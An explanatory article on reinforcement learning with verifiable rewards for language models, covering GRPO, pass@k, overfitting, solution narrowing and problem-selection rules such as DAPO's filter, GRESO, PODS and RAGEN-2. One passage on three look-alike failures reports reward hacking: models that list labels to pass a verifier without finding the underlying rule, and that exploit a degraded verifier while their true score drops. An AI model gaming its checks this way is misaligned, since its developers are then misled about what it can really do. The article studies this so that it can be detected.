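# Overfitting to Informative Rollouts in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models, and Sampling Schedules as a Remedy

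## How reinforcement learning from sampled answers works, and what overfitting means in it

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. On tasks where a program can check the answer, mainly mathematics and coding, it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models trained successfully with RLVR.

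The program that checks the answers is called the verifier. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, the verifier extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with 77. If the task is to write a function for Fibonacci numbers, it runs the function and compares the output with known values. It returns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in this basic form it ignores the reasoning behind the answer.

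At any point in training, a model learns nothing new from problems it always solves and has no correct answers to imitate on problems it never solves. Concentrating on the problems in between speeds up early training, but the model may then overfit, meaning that its reward on the training problems keeps rising after its performance on anything else has stopped improving.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to a problem. One training step runs as follows.

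1. The training program draws a batch of problems.
2. The current policy writes several answers to each problem. One complete answer, reasoning included, is a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group.
3. The verifier gives each rollout a reward.
4. The program turns each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the rollout did than a baseline for its problem.
5. The program adjusts the model's weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative one less probable.

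The updated policy then generates the rollouts for the next batch. The open model Olmo 3, for example, was trained on 64 problems per step with eight rollouts each (Wolfe, *GRPO++*).

Algorithms differ most in how they compute the advantage. An older one, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as its baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, needs no second network. It compares each rollout with the others in its group:

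advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The average squared deviation from the mean is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get +2.65 and the rest −0.38, so a correct rollout gets a stronger push when correct rollouts are rarer in its group.

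If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a group contributes nothing to the update, although its rollouts take as much computing time as any others. In one experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a reward for the final outcome alone gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps. Problems whose rollouts differ in reward are high-signal, meaning they produce a large expected update. Many training recipes include some form of selection, a rule that lets such data into the update more often or gives it more weight.

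Most versions of the weight update use clipping, which limits how far one update can move the probability of any token (a word or fragment of a word). GRPO, in its usual form, assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so a decisive reasoning step and a mistaken one in the same answer get the same advantage.

### What the scores measure

A problem's success rate, written p, is the probability that the current policy solves it in one attempt. Training can only estimate p from rollouts. With eight rollouts, the estimate is always a multiple of 1/8, and a problem with p = 0.05 will show no successes in about two out of three groups of eight. Leaving aside clipping and similar refinements, RLVR maximises the average of p over the training problems (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*).

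That average is also known as pass@1. More generally, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 0.01, pass@1 is 1%, pass@8 about 8% and pass@256 about 92%. Averaged over many problems, pass@k can fall while pass@1 stays the same. Suppose a policy solves each of two problems half the time, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. Average pass@1 stays at 50%, while average pass@8 drops from 99.6% to 50%. This is why researchers such as Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, treat pass@k as a proxy for a model's performance ceiling. But p is the total probability of all correct answers to a problem, so pass@k doesn't show whether the model has one way of solving it or ten.

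A score also means little without knowing which problems it was measured on. The easiest test uses the training problems. A harder test uses held-out problems, which resemble the training set in subject and difficulty but were not used in training. More difficult problems of the same kind are more demanding still, and problems from other subjects test whether any general ability has changed. Chen and colleagues, for instance, train on the MATH collection of competition problems, validate on a held-out set called MATH-500, and then test on more difficult mathematics benchmarks.

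Authors use labels such as "out-of-distribution" for different levels of generalization. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLoop*, apply the term to a mathematics contest after training on other mathematics problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) applies it to different puzzle types within one collection of logic puzzles, where training on a single puzzle raised accuracy on others of its type but did little for the rest. Transfer can also extend further than one would expect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small model on one mathematics problem, and its score on ARC-Easy, a test of non-mathematical reasoning, rose from 48.0% to 55.8%. Training on 1,209 mathematics problems instead lowered the score from 48.0% to 42.2%.

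### Three failures that look alike

People tend to say that a model has overfitted when its training reward rises but its performance elsewhere does not, though at least three different things can be happening.

The model may have memorised its training problems, becoming more reliable or more fixed in its answers to them without improving on new problems of the same kind. RLVR training data contain no worked solutions, so memorising rarely means reciting one. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, looked for other signs of it. They trained a model of 7 billion parameters for 200 steps and compared its answers to problems it had seen with its answers to problems it had not. Both sets of answers grew more uniform, but the answers to seen problems did so more, with 4,673 recurring three-word fragments of symbolic reasoning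 against 3,476 for unseen problems. A detector built on this uniformity separated seen from unseen problems with an average score of 0.70 across eight models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so memorising leaves a real but weak trace. The best of the older detectors, which look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability, reached 0.60.

Narrowing is a separate effect, a loss of variety among correct answers. The verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, so the reward does nothing to preserve variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a graph-colouring problem with six valid solutions. Ordinary training raised accuracy on it, but a single colouring came to dominate the output. The paper measures variety as the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers differ, 1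 − Σq², where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. Six equally common solutions score 0.83, and a single solution scores 0.

Narrowing hurts when someone samples many answers and needs only one to work. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target and for which a solver can list every solution. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5% while pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The puzzles were held out from training, so memorising the training set cannot explain these results.

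The third failure lies in the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task in which the model should find the rule behind a set of labelled examples. Trained models often skip the rule and list each example's label, which the verifier accepts because it checks only the labels. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes such answers more generally as satisfying the check while evading the reasoning that the task was meant to require. The damage depends on the verifier. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 150 training steps with an exact reward raised a model's score on held-out problems from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. After the same number of steps with a degraded verifier, the verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. Besides outright decline, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports runs in which a faulty verifier only slowed learning, and runs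 in which true performance levelled off too low.

Lambert calls this third case over-optimisation and distinguishes it from overfitting. In overfitting, training and held-out scores measure the same task on different data, and they diverge. In over-optimisation, the model does get better at what the metric measures, but the metric was imperfect from the start. Testing on new problems with the same verifier therefore does not expose an exploit, since a trick that gets past the verifier on one problem will usually work on the next. Detecting an exploit requires a better judgement of the same answers, detecting memorising requires new problems marked by the same verifier, and detecting narrowing requires pass@k or a count of distinct solutions. The failures can also occur together. The trace of memorising that Zhang and colleagues detect is itself a kind of narrowing, which is stronger on the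 problems that the model has practised.

### Overfitting to data that the model writes itself

The familiar form of overfitting occurs in supervised training on fixed labelled examples. A person or a stronger model supplies a target answer to each problem, and training raises the probability of that exact text. After enough passes, the model can reproduce the text, and its error on new examples begins to rise. RLVR has no target text. The policy generates new answers at every step, and the verifier only scores each one. Once the policy solves a problem every time, the advantages vanish and the problem stops contributing to the update, whereas supervised training keeps raising the probability of a fixed target until the model assigns it almost all the probability.

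This lets RLVR train on the same problem many times with surprisingly little overfitting. In the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on the best single problem raised the score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as training on the set of 1,209 problems did. Accuracy on the training problem neared 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Overfitting became visible only after about 1,400 steps of 1,024 rollouts each. By then the model mixed its correct solution to the training problem with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems were still readable and accurate.

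Part of the gain from training on one problem came from learning to format answers properly, and a bonus for varied output, with no reward for correctness, raised the MATH-500 score by 27 points, so the result does not prove that one problem can teach mathematics. The comparison run, which used 1,209 problems, is more relevant to overfitting. Its test scores showed no significant improvement after step 1,000, although training accuracy had not levelled off by step 2,000. Test performance can therefore stall without a perfect training score, and it can keep improving after the training score is perfect.

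Self-written data also carry a risk that carefully checked examples avoid, because a rollout can reach the right answer through false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, collected such statements from correct rollouts on factual questions and tested whether six open models later picked them out in multiple-choice form. Recall rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, against 0.17 for false statements the models had produced on questions outside the training set. The rise was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the claim within the same rollout. The models went through their 3,609 training questions only once, so this memorising does not require repeated passes. The gap between the two sets is hard to explain except by the reward, though a multiple-choice test does not show how often a model would produce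 the falsehood without being shown it.

Zeng and colleagues coined the term "RL overfitting" after a training run of ordinary size. Their 7-billion-parameter model's reward rose for over 700 steps, but its accuracy and pass@32 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) stalled or fell from around step 140. The exam has only 30 problems, so the exact turning point is not very reliable, but a gap of more than 500 steps is hard to attribute to noise.

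In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO but, every ten steps, kept only the single strongest component of the accumulated change in the weights. Training reward was clearly lower than in normal GRPO, yet test accuracy was nearly the same. They infer that much of the extra reward in normal training reflects a fit to the training set. This is weaker evidence, because the extra reward came with little gain in test accuracy rather than a loss. The restricted models also did markedly worse on a safety benchmark, so the discarded changes had some benefit.

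The run by Zeng and colleagues is also hard to interpret because it used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, as published, discards groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. If the run kept this feature, it was already concentrating its updates on informative problems, and we cannot tell from one curve whether this made the stall come sooner, delayed it or had no effect. Selecting problems for a target test can clearly improve performance on it. Hübotter and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 problems selected for their relevance to a target test and another on 1,000 drawn uniformly, and on AIME 2024 the first reached 50.8% and the second 41.7%. A separate question is when training on the most informative data stops helping away from the target, and whether a sampling schedule, which changes the selection as training proceeds, can prevent this.

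## How informative problems and rollouts are selected

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts with identical rewards, and every selection rule below is based on that fact. Some rules select whole problems, and others select single rollouts within a problem. Some apply before the policy generates its answers, which saves compute, while others need the rewards first.

### Why the signal peaks at medium difficulty

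Suppose the verifier returns 1 or 0 and the policy solves a problem with success rate p. The mean reward is then p. A correct rollout lies 1 − p above the mean and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance of the reward is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

GRPO divides each rollout's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, a correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Weighting the size of each by how often it occurs gives the expected absolute advantage:

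p × √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

Both quantities are zero when the policy always fails or always succeeds, and both are largest at p = 0.5.

| Success rate p | Reward variance | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Expected absolute advantage | Chance that 8 rollouts differ in reward | Chance that 16 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | +4.36 | −0.23 | 0.44 | 34% | 56% |
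| 0.5 | 0.25 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | +0.23 | −4.36 | 0.44 | 34% | 56% |

When a rollout is correct with probability p = 0.05, the rare correct rollout has a very large effect on the update, while the incorrect ones, 19 in 20, have almost none. At p = 0.95, the policy learns almost entirely from its rare mistakes.

The same factor appears in the update itself. Each rollout moves the weights by its advantage times a direction, the one that most quickly makes that rollout more probable. Averaged over many rollouts for one problem, and without the division by the standard deviation, the update comes to

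p(1 − p) × (average direction of correct rollouts − average direction of wrong rollouts)

With the division, the first factor becomes √(p(1 − p)). If the second factor is the same for two problems, one at p = 0.5 then moves the weights 2.3 times as far as one at p = 0.05. Without the division, it moves them 5.3 times as far.

Reward variance cannot measure the second factor. A problem whose right and wrong answers differ only by a lucky guess can have as much variance as one whose answers differ by a sound step of reasoning. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) prove in *RAGEN-2* that, for rewards of any kind, the reward-driven update before any division by the standard deviation is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the reward. Because this is only an upper limit, a problem with low variance must give a weak signal, but one with high variance need not give a useful one.

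### Discarding groups with identical rewards

The simplest rule is dynamic sampling, which is part of DAPO (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the variant of GRPO used in the "RL overfitting" run described earlier. The policy writes a group of 16 rollouts for each problem in a batch of 512. The training program scores them, discards every group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and stores the rest. It repeats this with more problems until the store is full, then computes the advantages and updates the policy.

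DAPO's filter removes whole groups, so each remaining rollout has the same advantage as in plain GRPO. In plain GRPO, the groups that DAPO discards take up places in the batch. As the policy improves, more groups become all correct, so fewer problems contribute to the update and it gets noisier. DAPO's filter keeps the number of contributing problems constant.

Yu and colleagues added their changes to GRPO one at a time, training a 32-billion-parameter model. Four other changes raised the score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 42%, and the filter then raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. They give one score per change and tried only one order, so the exact size of the eight-point gain may not be reliable. However, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, also found that GRPO with the filter beat plain GRPO on average across several mathematics benchmarks. Even with the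 filter, the final training reward in Yu and colleagues' experiments often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which they interpret as overfitting to the training set.

The drawback is that generating the discarded rollouts takes computing time. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which presents a small model for Chinese school mathematics, reports having to generate three to nine times as many samples per batch. It also describes saving the many good groups that did not fit in a full batch for the next one. Yu and colleagues report that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps and the longest answers determine how long generation takes.

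*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it, and the filter made each step over 25% slower. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a problem and leave only wrong ones to compare. DAPO's published rule cannot do this, because it keeps or drops all of a problem's responses together. Either the code differed from that rule or the explanation is wrong, so the result is weak evidence against DAPO, though it does show that a filter of this general kind can limit improvement later in training.

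Another objection to DAPO's filter, that it neglects hard problems, applies equally to plain GRPO. With 16 rollouts, a problem at p = 0.01 produces a mixed group only 15% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO therefore biases training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty and may limit progress at the edge of the model's ability. This is true, but plain GRPO learns nothing from unmixed groups either. If the replacements come from the same pool of problems, the filter divides the average reward-driven update by the share of mixed groups, without changing each problem's relative weight. When one group in five is mixed, the update is five times as large and less noisy.

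*Reinforce-Ada* changes the relative weights by giving harder problems more rollouts. For a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, the policy needs five attempts at p = 0.5, 59 at p = 0.05 and 299 at p = 0.01, so a fixed group size suits only the easier problems. The extra attempts add correct answers to some groups that would otherwise have none, but the compute required rises steeply with difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) has a similar aim but uses less compute. It keeps DAPO's filter and increases the advantage of correct answers on hard problems, which can't help when the policy finds no correct answers.

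### Skipping problems before the policy answers them

Zheng and colleagues tried to avoid generating the useless groups. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, the share of problems with mixed rewards fell to about 20% late in training. At that point, DAPO's filter has to generate about five groups for each one it keeps.

A problem's past rewards were a good guide to whether it would be useful. Of the problems whose rollouts all got the same reward in one pass through the data, over 90% had also given identical rewards in an earlier pass. But about 20% of the problems that had once given identical rewards became useful again, so deleting such problems permanently would remove some that the model was about to learn.

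Their method, GRESO, skips a problem with probability

1 − bᶻ

where z is the number of times in a row that the problem has most recently given identical rewards, and b is a number between 0 and 1. With b = 0.5, the program skips a problem half the time after one such group, 75% of the time after two and 88% after three. A single mixed group resets z to zero, and the program stops skipping the problem. Any groups that still come out with identical rewards go through DAPO's filter as before.

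The program also adjusts b during training to follow the model's progress. It keeps one value for problems the policy always solves and another for problems it never solves. The target is for always-solved problems to make up 8.3% of those sampled in a step. If they exceed it, their b falls by one percentage point, and otherwise it rises by one. The target for never-solved problems is 16.7%, on the reasoning that an improving model has more to gain from retrying hard problems than easy ones.

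GRESO also saves a smaller amount of computation in the last round of generation. DAPO generates a full round even if the batch lacks only a few groups, whereas GRESO estimates how many problems it needs to fill the batch and samples 25% more. If the batch lacks 64 groups and 20% of the groups so far have had identical rewards, GRESO samples 1.25 × 64/0.8 = 100 problems.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, GRESO cut the time for 1,000 training steps from 178 hours to 88. The best version of the model took 6.3 million rollouts to train with GRESO, compared with 13.1 million with DAPO's filter. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.5% with GRESO and 57.8% with DAPO's filter. Across all six combinations of model and training set, GRESO's average accuracy ranged from 0.5 points below that of DAPO's filter to 0.6 points above it.

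This is good evidence that most of the skipped rollouts were useless. It is weaker evidence about overfitting, because Zheng and colleagues tested each model every 50 steps and reported the version with the best average on those same benchmarks. A model that peaked and then declined would score as well in this comparison as one that stayed at its peak.

### Keeping the rollouts with the most contrast

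A training program can also select among the rollouts for a single problem. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) proposes this because graphics processors (GPUs) can generate many rollouts at once efficiently, but updating the weights takes much more memory. In the paper's measurements on a 3-billion-parameter model, generation time per token fell 21-fold as the number of rollouts per GPU rose from 8 to 512, while the update ran out of memory above 32. The proposed method, PODS (policy optimization with down-sampling), generates many rollouts and trains on a few.

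1. The policy writes n rollouts for a problem, and the verifier scores them.
2. The program sorts them by reward and keeps the m rollouts whose rewards have the largest variance.
3. It computes advantages from the mean and standard deviation of those m rollouts alone.
4. It updates the policy on them.

In the second step, the program only has to try subsets that take some rollouts from the top of the list and the rest from the bottom. One of these always has the highest variance, because replacing a kept rollout with an unused one farther from the mean, on the same side, never lowers the variance. When rewards are 0 or 1 and there are enough rollouts of each kind, the best subset is half correct and half wrong.

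If three of 16 rollouts are correct and the program keeps four, it keeps two correct and two wrong, and drops one correct and 11 wrong. The choice among rollouts with equal rewards is arbitrary. In the full group, the mean reward is 3/16 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.390, which would give each correct rollout an advantage of +2.08 and each wrong one −0.48. In the subset, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

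Computing the advantages before selection would give the four kept rollouts +2.08, +2.08, −0.48 and −0.48. These add up to +3.20, so the update would tend to reinforce whatever rollouts were kept. Advantages computed after selection add up to zero. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and got better accuracy by computing advantages after selection, though they tested this on only one model. The drawback is that a correct answer now gets +1 whether three or 13 of the 16 rollouts were correct. This bias removes GRPO's stronger push for rare successes and changes what training maximises.

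In six settings, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and problems from mathematics and chemistry, PODS came within 1% of GRPO's peak test accuracy 1.7 to 3 times as fast as GRPO did. In the four settings with a single GPU, PODS generated two to eight times as many rollouts as plain GRPO, so it had more to choose from. It trained on half as many rollouts as GRPO in one of these settings, the same number in two, and twice as many in the one with the threefold speed-up, so selection may not explain all of that speed-up. In the two settings with eight GPUs, both methods generated 512 rollouts per problem, and PODS trained on only 128 of them. It was 1.7 times as fast in both, which suggests that the other three quarters of the rollouts added little to the update.

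The contrast between good and bad answers matters more than the quality of the kept answers. On GSM8K, the largest-variance rule beat choosing rollouts at random, spreading the choice evenly over the range of rewards, and keeping only the highest-reward rollouts, which deprives the policy of negative examples. Generating more rollouts helped up to about 64 per problem and hurt beyond 128, where the extra generation time outweighed the benefit of a better selection. Training on fewer than 16 rollouts reduced accuracy only slightly until about four remained.

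PODS also outperformed GRPO when Xu and colleagues tested two of the GSM8K-trained models on the harder MATH collection, so the gain was not specific to the original test set. It is less clear how much of the gain came from better mathematics, because the reward gave separate credit for a correct answer, the right format and correctly placed tags. Keeping the rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards will sometimes contrast well-formatted answers with badly formatted ones, which may have helped the model learn the format faster.

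### Keeping the problems that hold most of the variance

DAPO's filter treats all mixed groups alike. A stricter rule ranks problems by reward variance and keeps only those with the highest variance. Researchers have tested this rule mostly on agents, which are models that take a series of actions and see the result of each before choosing the next.

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and found that many runs improved at first and then collapsed. The models' reasoning was varied at the start but turned into a few fixed phrases. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward held up until about step 90. Training only on the most informative problems, those with the widest spread of rewards, delayed or prevented the collapse. With proximal policy optimization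 (PPO), training was stable for 100 steps on all problems and for 140 steps on the top 75%, and it did not collapse on the top half. GRPO benefited less.

*RAGEN-2* replaces the fixed percentage with a share of the batch's total variance, normally 90%. Suppose eight problems have reward variances of 6.0, 2.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, which add up to 10. The program goes down the list until it has at least 9.0, which takes the top three problems (6.0 + 2.5 + 0.8 = 9.3), and ignores the other five. If all eight had equal variance, it would keep all eight. The rule tightens by itself during training, as more problems give near-identical rewards. (Variances above 0.25 are possible because rewards in these games are not always 0 or 1.)

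Wang, Gui and colleagues tested the rule mainly on a 3-billion-parameter model, using eight problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The largest gain was in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Peak success with PPO rose from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake. It hardly changed on two mathematical tasks where the model trained without filtering already scored above 90%. The average over tasks improved for all 11 combinations of model, algorithm and input type.

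In the clearest test of reward variance itself, the Sokoban problems in each step were split into quarters by variance, and a separate model was trained on each quarter.

| Quarter trained on | Range of reward variance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% |
| Lowest variance | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% |

Training on the quarter of problems with the highest variance worked almost twice as well as training on the quarter with the lowest. The first quarter did only slightly better than the second, and the third did slightly worse than the fourth, although Wang, Gui and colleagues describe a steady decline. The large drop is between problems with substantial variance and problems with almost none, which supports discarding the latter but gives little reason to prefer the problems with the highest variance among the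 rest.

Their comparison of filter settings is consistent with this. Keeping 90% of the variance gave a peak of 38%, while keeping 50% gave only 29%. With a fixed number of problems, keeping half gave 44% and keeping a quarter gave 22%. The unfiltered run peaked at 17% and later collapsed, but none of the runs with a variance filter collapsed.

However, Sokoban results vary considerably between runs. In what seems to be the same setting, *RAGEN-2* reports peaks of 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% without the filter in different comparisons, and 23.6%, 28.9% and 38% with it. Filtering raised the peak in every comparison, but differences of a few points between filters mean little. Even a run that kept the half of the problems with the lowest variance reached 29%, well above the unfiltered run, which is hard to explain if filtering helps only by selecting high-variance problems.

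Training on more problems per step may also provide part of the benefit without any filter. In Sokoban, with the total fixed at 128 rollouts per step, an unfiltered run on 32 problems with four rollouts each reached 24.2%, about the same as the filtered run on eight problems with 16 rollouts each (23.6%). Filtering the 32-problem run raised its result to 27.4%.

Selecting problems also worked better here than selecting rollouts. Keeping the high-variance problems raised the success rate from 12.9% to 23.6%, while keeping all eight problems but only the highest- and lowest-reward rollouts of each raised it to 16.8%. Each action in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so even rollouts that all fail can differ slightly in reward, and picking the extremes of such a group magnifies meaningless differences. These results are consistent with those for PODS, whose main benefit is speed. PODS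 helps by generating more rollouts than it could feasibly train on, or by reducing the computation needed for the update, and the Sokoban comparison did not measure either effect.

The filter can also hurt performance. In FrozenLake with GRPO, it lowered peak success by 3.0 points in the main comparison and by 5.0 in another setting. To check whether filtering is likely to help, Wang, Gui and colleagues propose dividing the standard deviation of the problems' reward variances by their mean, which requires only one batch of rollouts. A high ratio means that some problems have much more variance than others, so the filter can pick out the more informative ones. When the ratio is low, the problems are all about equally informative, and the filter discards useful data more or less at random. The ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two Sokoban runs where filtering helped by 4.6 and 3.2 points, and 0.33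 in the FrozenLake run that lost 5.0. The check is sensible, but three runs are very few, the one failure was also in a different game, and we don't know how high the ratio must be for filtering to help.

Reward variance can also come from chance. When Wang, Gui and colleagues made the ice in FrozenLake more slippery, the filter kept a clear advantage until half of the moves were random. The advantage disappeared when 80% or more were random, because a problem's rewards then differed mostly by chance.

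### Reasoning that ignores the problem

Wang, Gui and colleagues also suggest why low-variance problems do harm instead of merely wasting time. Many training recipes add terms to the objective that don't depend on the reward, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model or an entropy bonus for varied output. These terms act on every problem. The reward-driven part of the update outweighs them when a problem's rewards are mixed, but when the rewards are nearly identical, they make up almost the whole update and push the model towards fluent, varied text that has little to do with the problem. Over many steps, the model starts to use the same stock reasoning on every problem, which the paper calls template collapse.

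Measurements of the update support the first half of this account. When Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted problems into six groups by reward variance, the reward-driven part of the update grew with variance, while the part from the other terms stayed flat. The quartile experiment supports the claim that the policy learns less from low-variance problems, but it does not isolate the cause, because the policy also always fails or always solves these problems.

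Template collapse is hard to see with the usual measure of variety. Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's text is, and total entropy splits into two parts:

variety of reasoning overall = variety within each problem + dependence of the reasoning on the problem

The last term is the mutual information between problem and reasoning, which measures how well one can tell from a piece of reasoning which problem it belongs to. If a model writes many different pieces of reasoning for each problem, but the same ones for every problem, the first term on the right is high and the second is close to zero.

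The paper estimates mutual information in several ways. The simplest computes the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning given each problem in the batch, then checks whether that probability is highest for the true problem. With 64 problems, reasoning that doesn't depend on its problem would pass this test 1.6% of the time. Across training runs, the best estimate had a correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, which makes it a better warning sign than entropy but still a weak one.

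The mutual-information figures do not all share a scale. In the quartile experiment, they fall from 0.95 for the highest-variance quarter to 0.73 for the lowest, but the estimate used is not stated. In the comparison of problem selection with rollout selection, the figure for problem selection is 1.80. That can't be the share of reasoning matched to the right problem, which never exceeds 1, so comparing figures from the two experiments would be a mistake.

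Results can safely be compared within each experiment, and some of these comparisons do not fit the explanation. Rollout selection had lower mutual information than no filter (0.20 against 0.83) but a higher success rate. Among the filter settings, the run with the highest success rate (45%) had one of the lowest scores for matching reasoning to problems (0.36), while a run filtered by answer length had the highest score (0.91) and the lowest success rate (16%).

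The account also cannot be the only reason that filtering helps. DAPO's objective has no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the original model, so a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to the update and cannot push the model towards stock phrases. Filtering out such groups still raised the AIME score by eight points, which fits the simpler explanation that a batch full of groups with mixed rewards gives a larger and less noisy update.

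## Why reinforcing early successes narrows the model

The selection rules above favour groups with mixed rewards because these groups produce the largest updates, but each update reinforces only the correct answers that the policy wrote. Suppose a problem has two valid solutions, A and B, and the policy writes A six times as often as B. The verifier rewards both equally, so GRPO gives them the same advantage within a group. But on average A appears in six times as many rollouts, so it gets six times as much reinforcement and becomes even more likely to appear in the next group.

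Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, work out how fast the gap grows. They assume a policy with a separate adjustable score for each kind of answer. In one step, the logarithm of the ratio of A to B then changes on average by

learning rate × advantage × group size × (probability of A − probability of B)

This is positive whenever A is ahead and increases with A's lead, and the reward does not counteract it. In a small simulation where the correct outputs started out equally likely, GRPO still ended up producing only one of them, and which one was random. Once B's probability is far below 1/(group size), most groups contain no B and so don't reinforce it, which makes B unlikely to recover.

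### When a correct answer loses probability

B can fall behind A and still become more probable if wrong answers lose enough probability. In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) study when B's probability falls. They call an update moderate sharpening if no kind of correct answer becomes less probable, and over-sharpening if at least one does.

Their analysis includes the penalty for moving away from the original model, here called the reference model. It is known as a KL penalty because it measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient β sets how strongly it counts. With unlimited samples, the policy with the best balance of advantage and penalty is

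new probability = reference probability × exp(advantage/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. All correct answers have the same advantage, so they all grow by the same factor. Z is the average factor over all answers, wrong ones included, so it can't exceed the factor for correct answers. No correct answer loses probability.

For a finite group of G rollouts, Fan and colleagues give a batch-optimal policy, the one towards which the group pushes the model:

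new probability = reference probability × exp(N × advantage/(βG)) / Z′

Here N is the number of times that kind of answer occurs in the group. If it doesn't occur, N is 0, the exponential is 1, and its probability is divided by Z′. When Z′ is greater than 1, every answer missing from the group loses probability, whether correct or not.

Suppose β = 1 and the policy writes A with probability 0.60, B with 0.10, and wrong answers, treated as a single kind, with 0.30. A group of eight happens to contain six As, two wrong answers and no B. Its rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

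| Kind of answer | Probability before | Times in group | Advantage | exp(N × advantage/8) | Probability × factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 6 | +0.577 | 1.542 | 0.925 | 0.758 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0 | none | 1 | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 2 | −1.732 | 0.649 | 0.195 | 0.160 |

The sixth column adds up to Z′ = 1.22. The total probability of a correct answer rises from 0.70 to 0.84, so any measure of accuracy improves, but the probability of B falls from 0.10 to 0.082. The chance that the next group of eight also contains no B rises from 43% to 50%. With unlimited samples, the probability of B would have risen to 0.136.

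Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

Z′ ≥ 1 + (s/β) × (probability of the least likely correct answer in the group − probability of the likeliest wrong one)

where s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example the bound is 1 + 0.433 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 1.13. They interpret a positive difference as a sign that the model already does well on the problem. The opposite case shows why. If A has probability 0.20, B 0.10 and a single wrong answer 0.70, a group of two As and six wrong answers gives Z′ = 0.86, and B rises to 0.116 without appearing at all, because pushing down the wrong answer frees probability for everything else.

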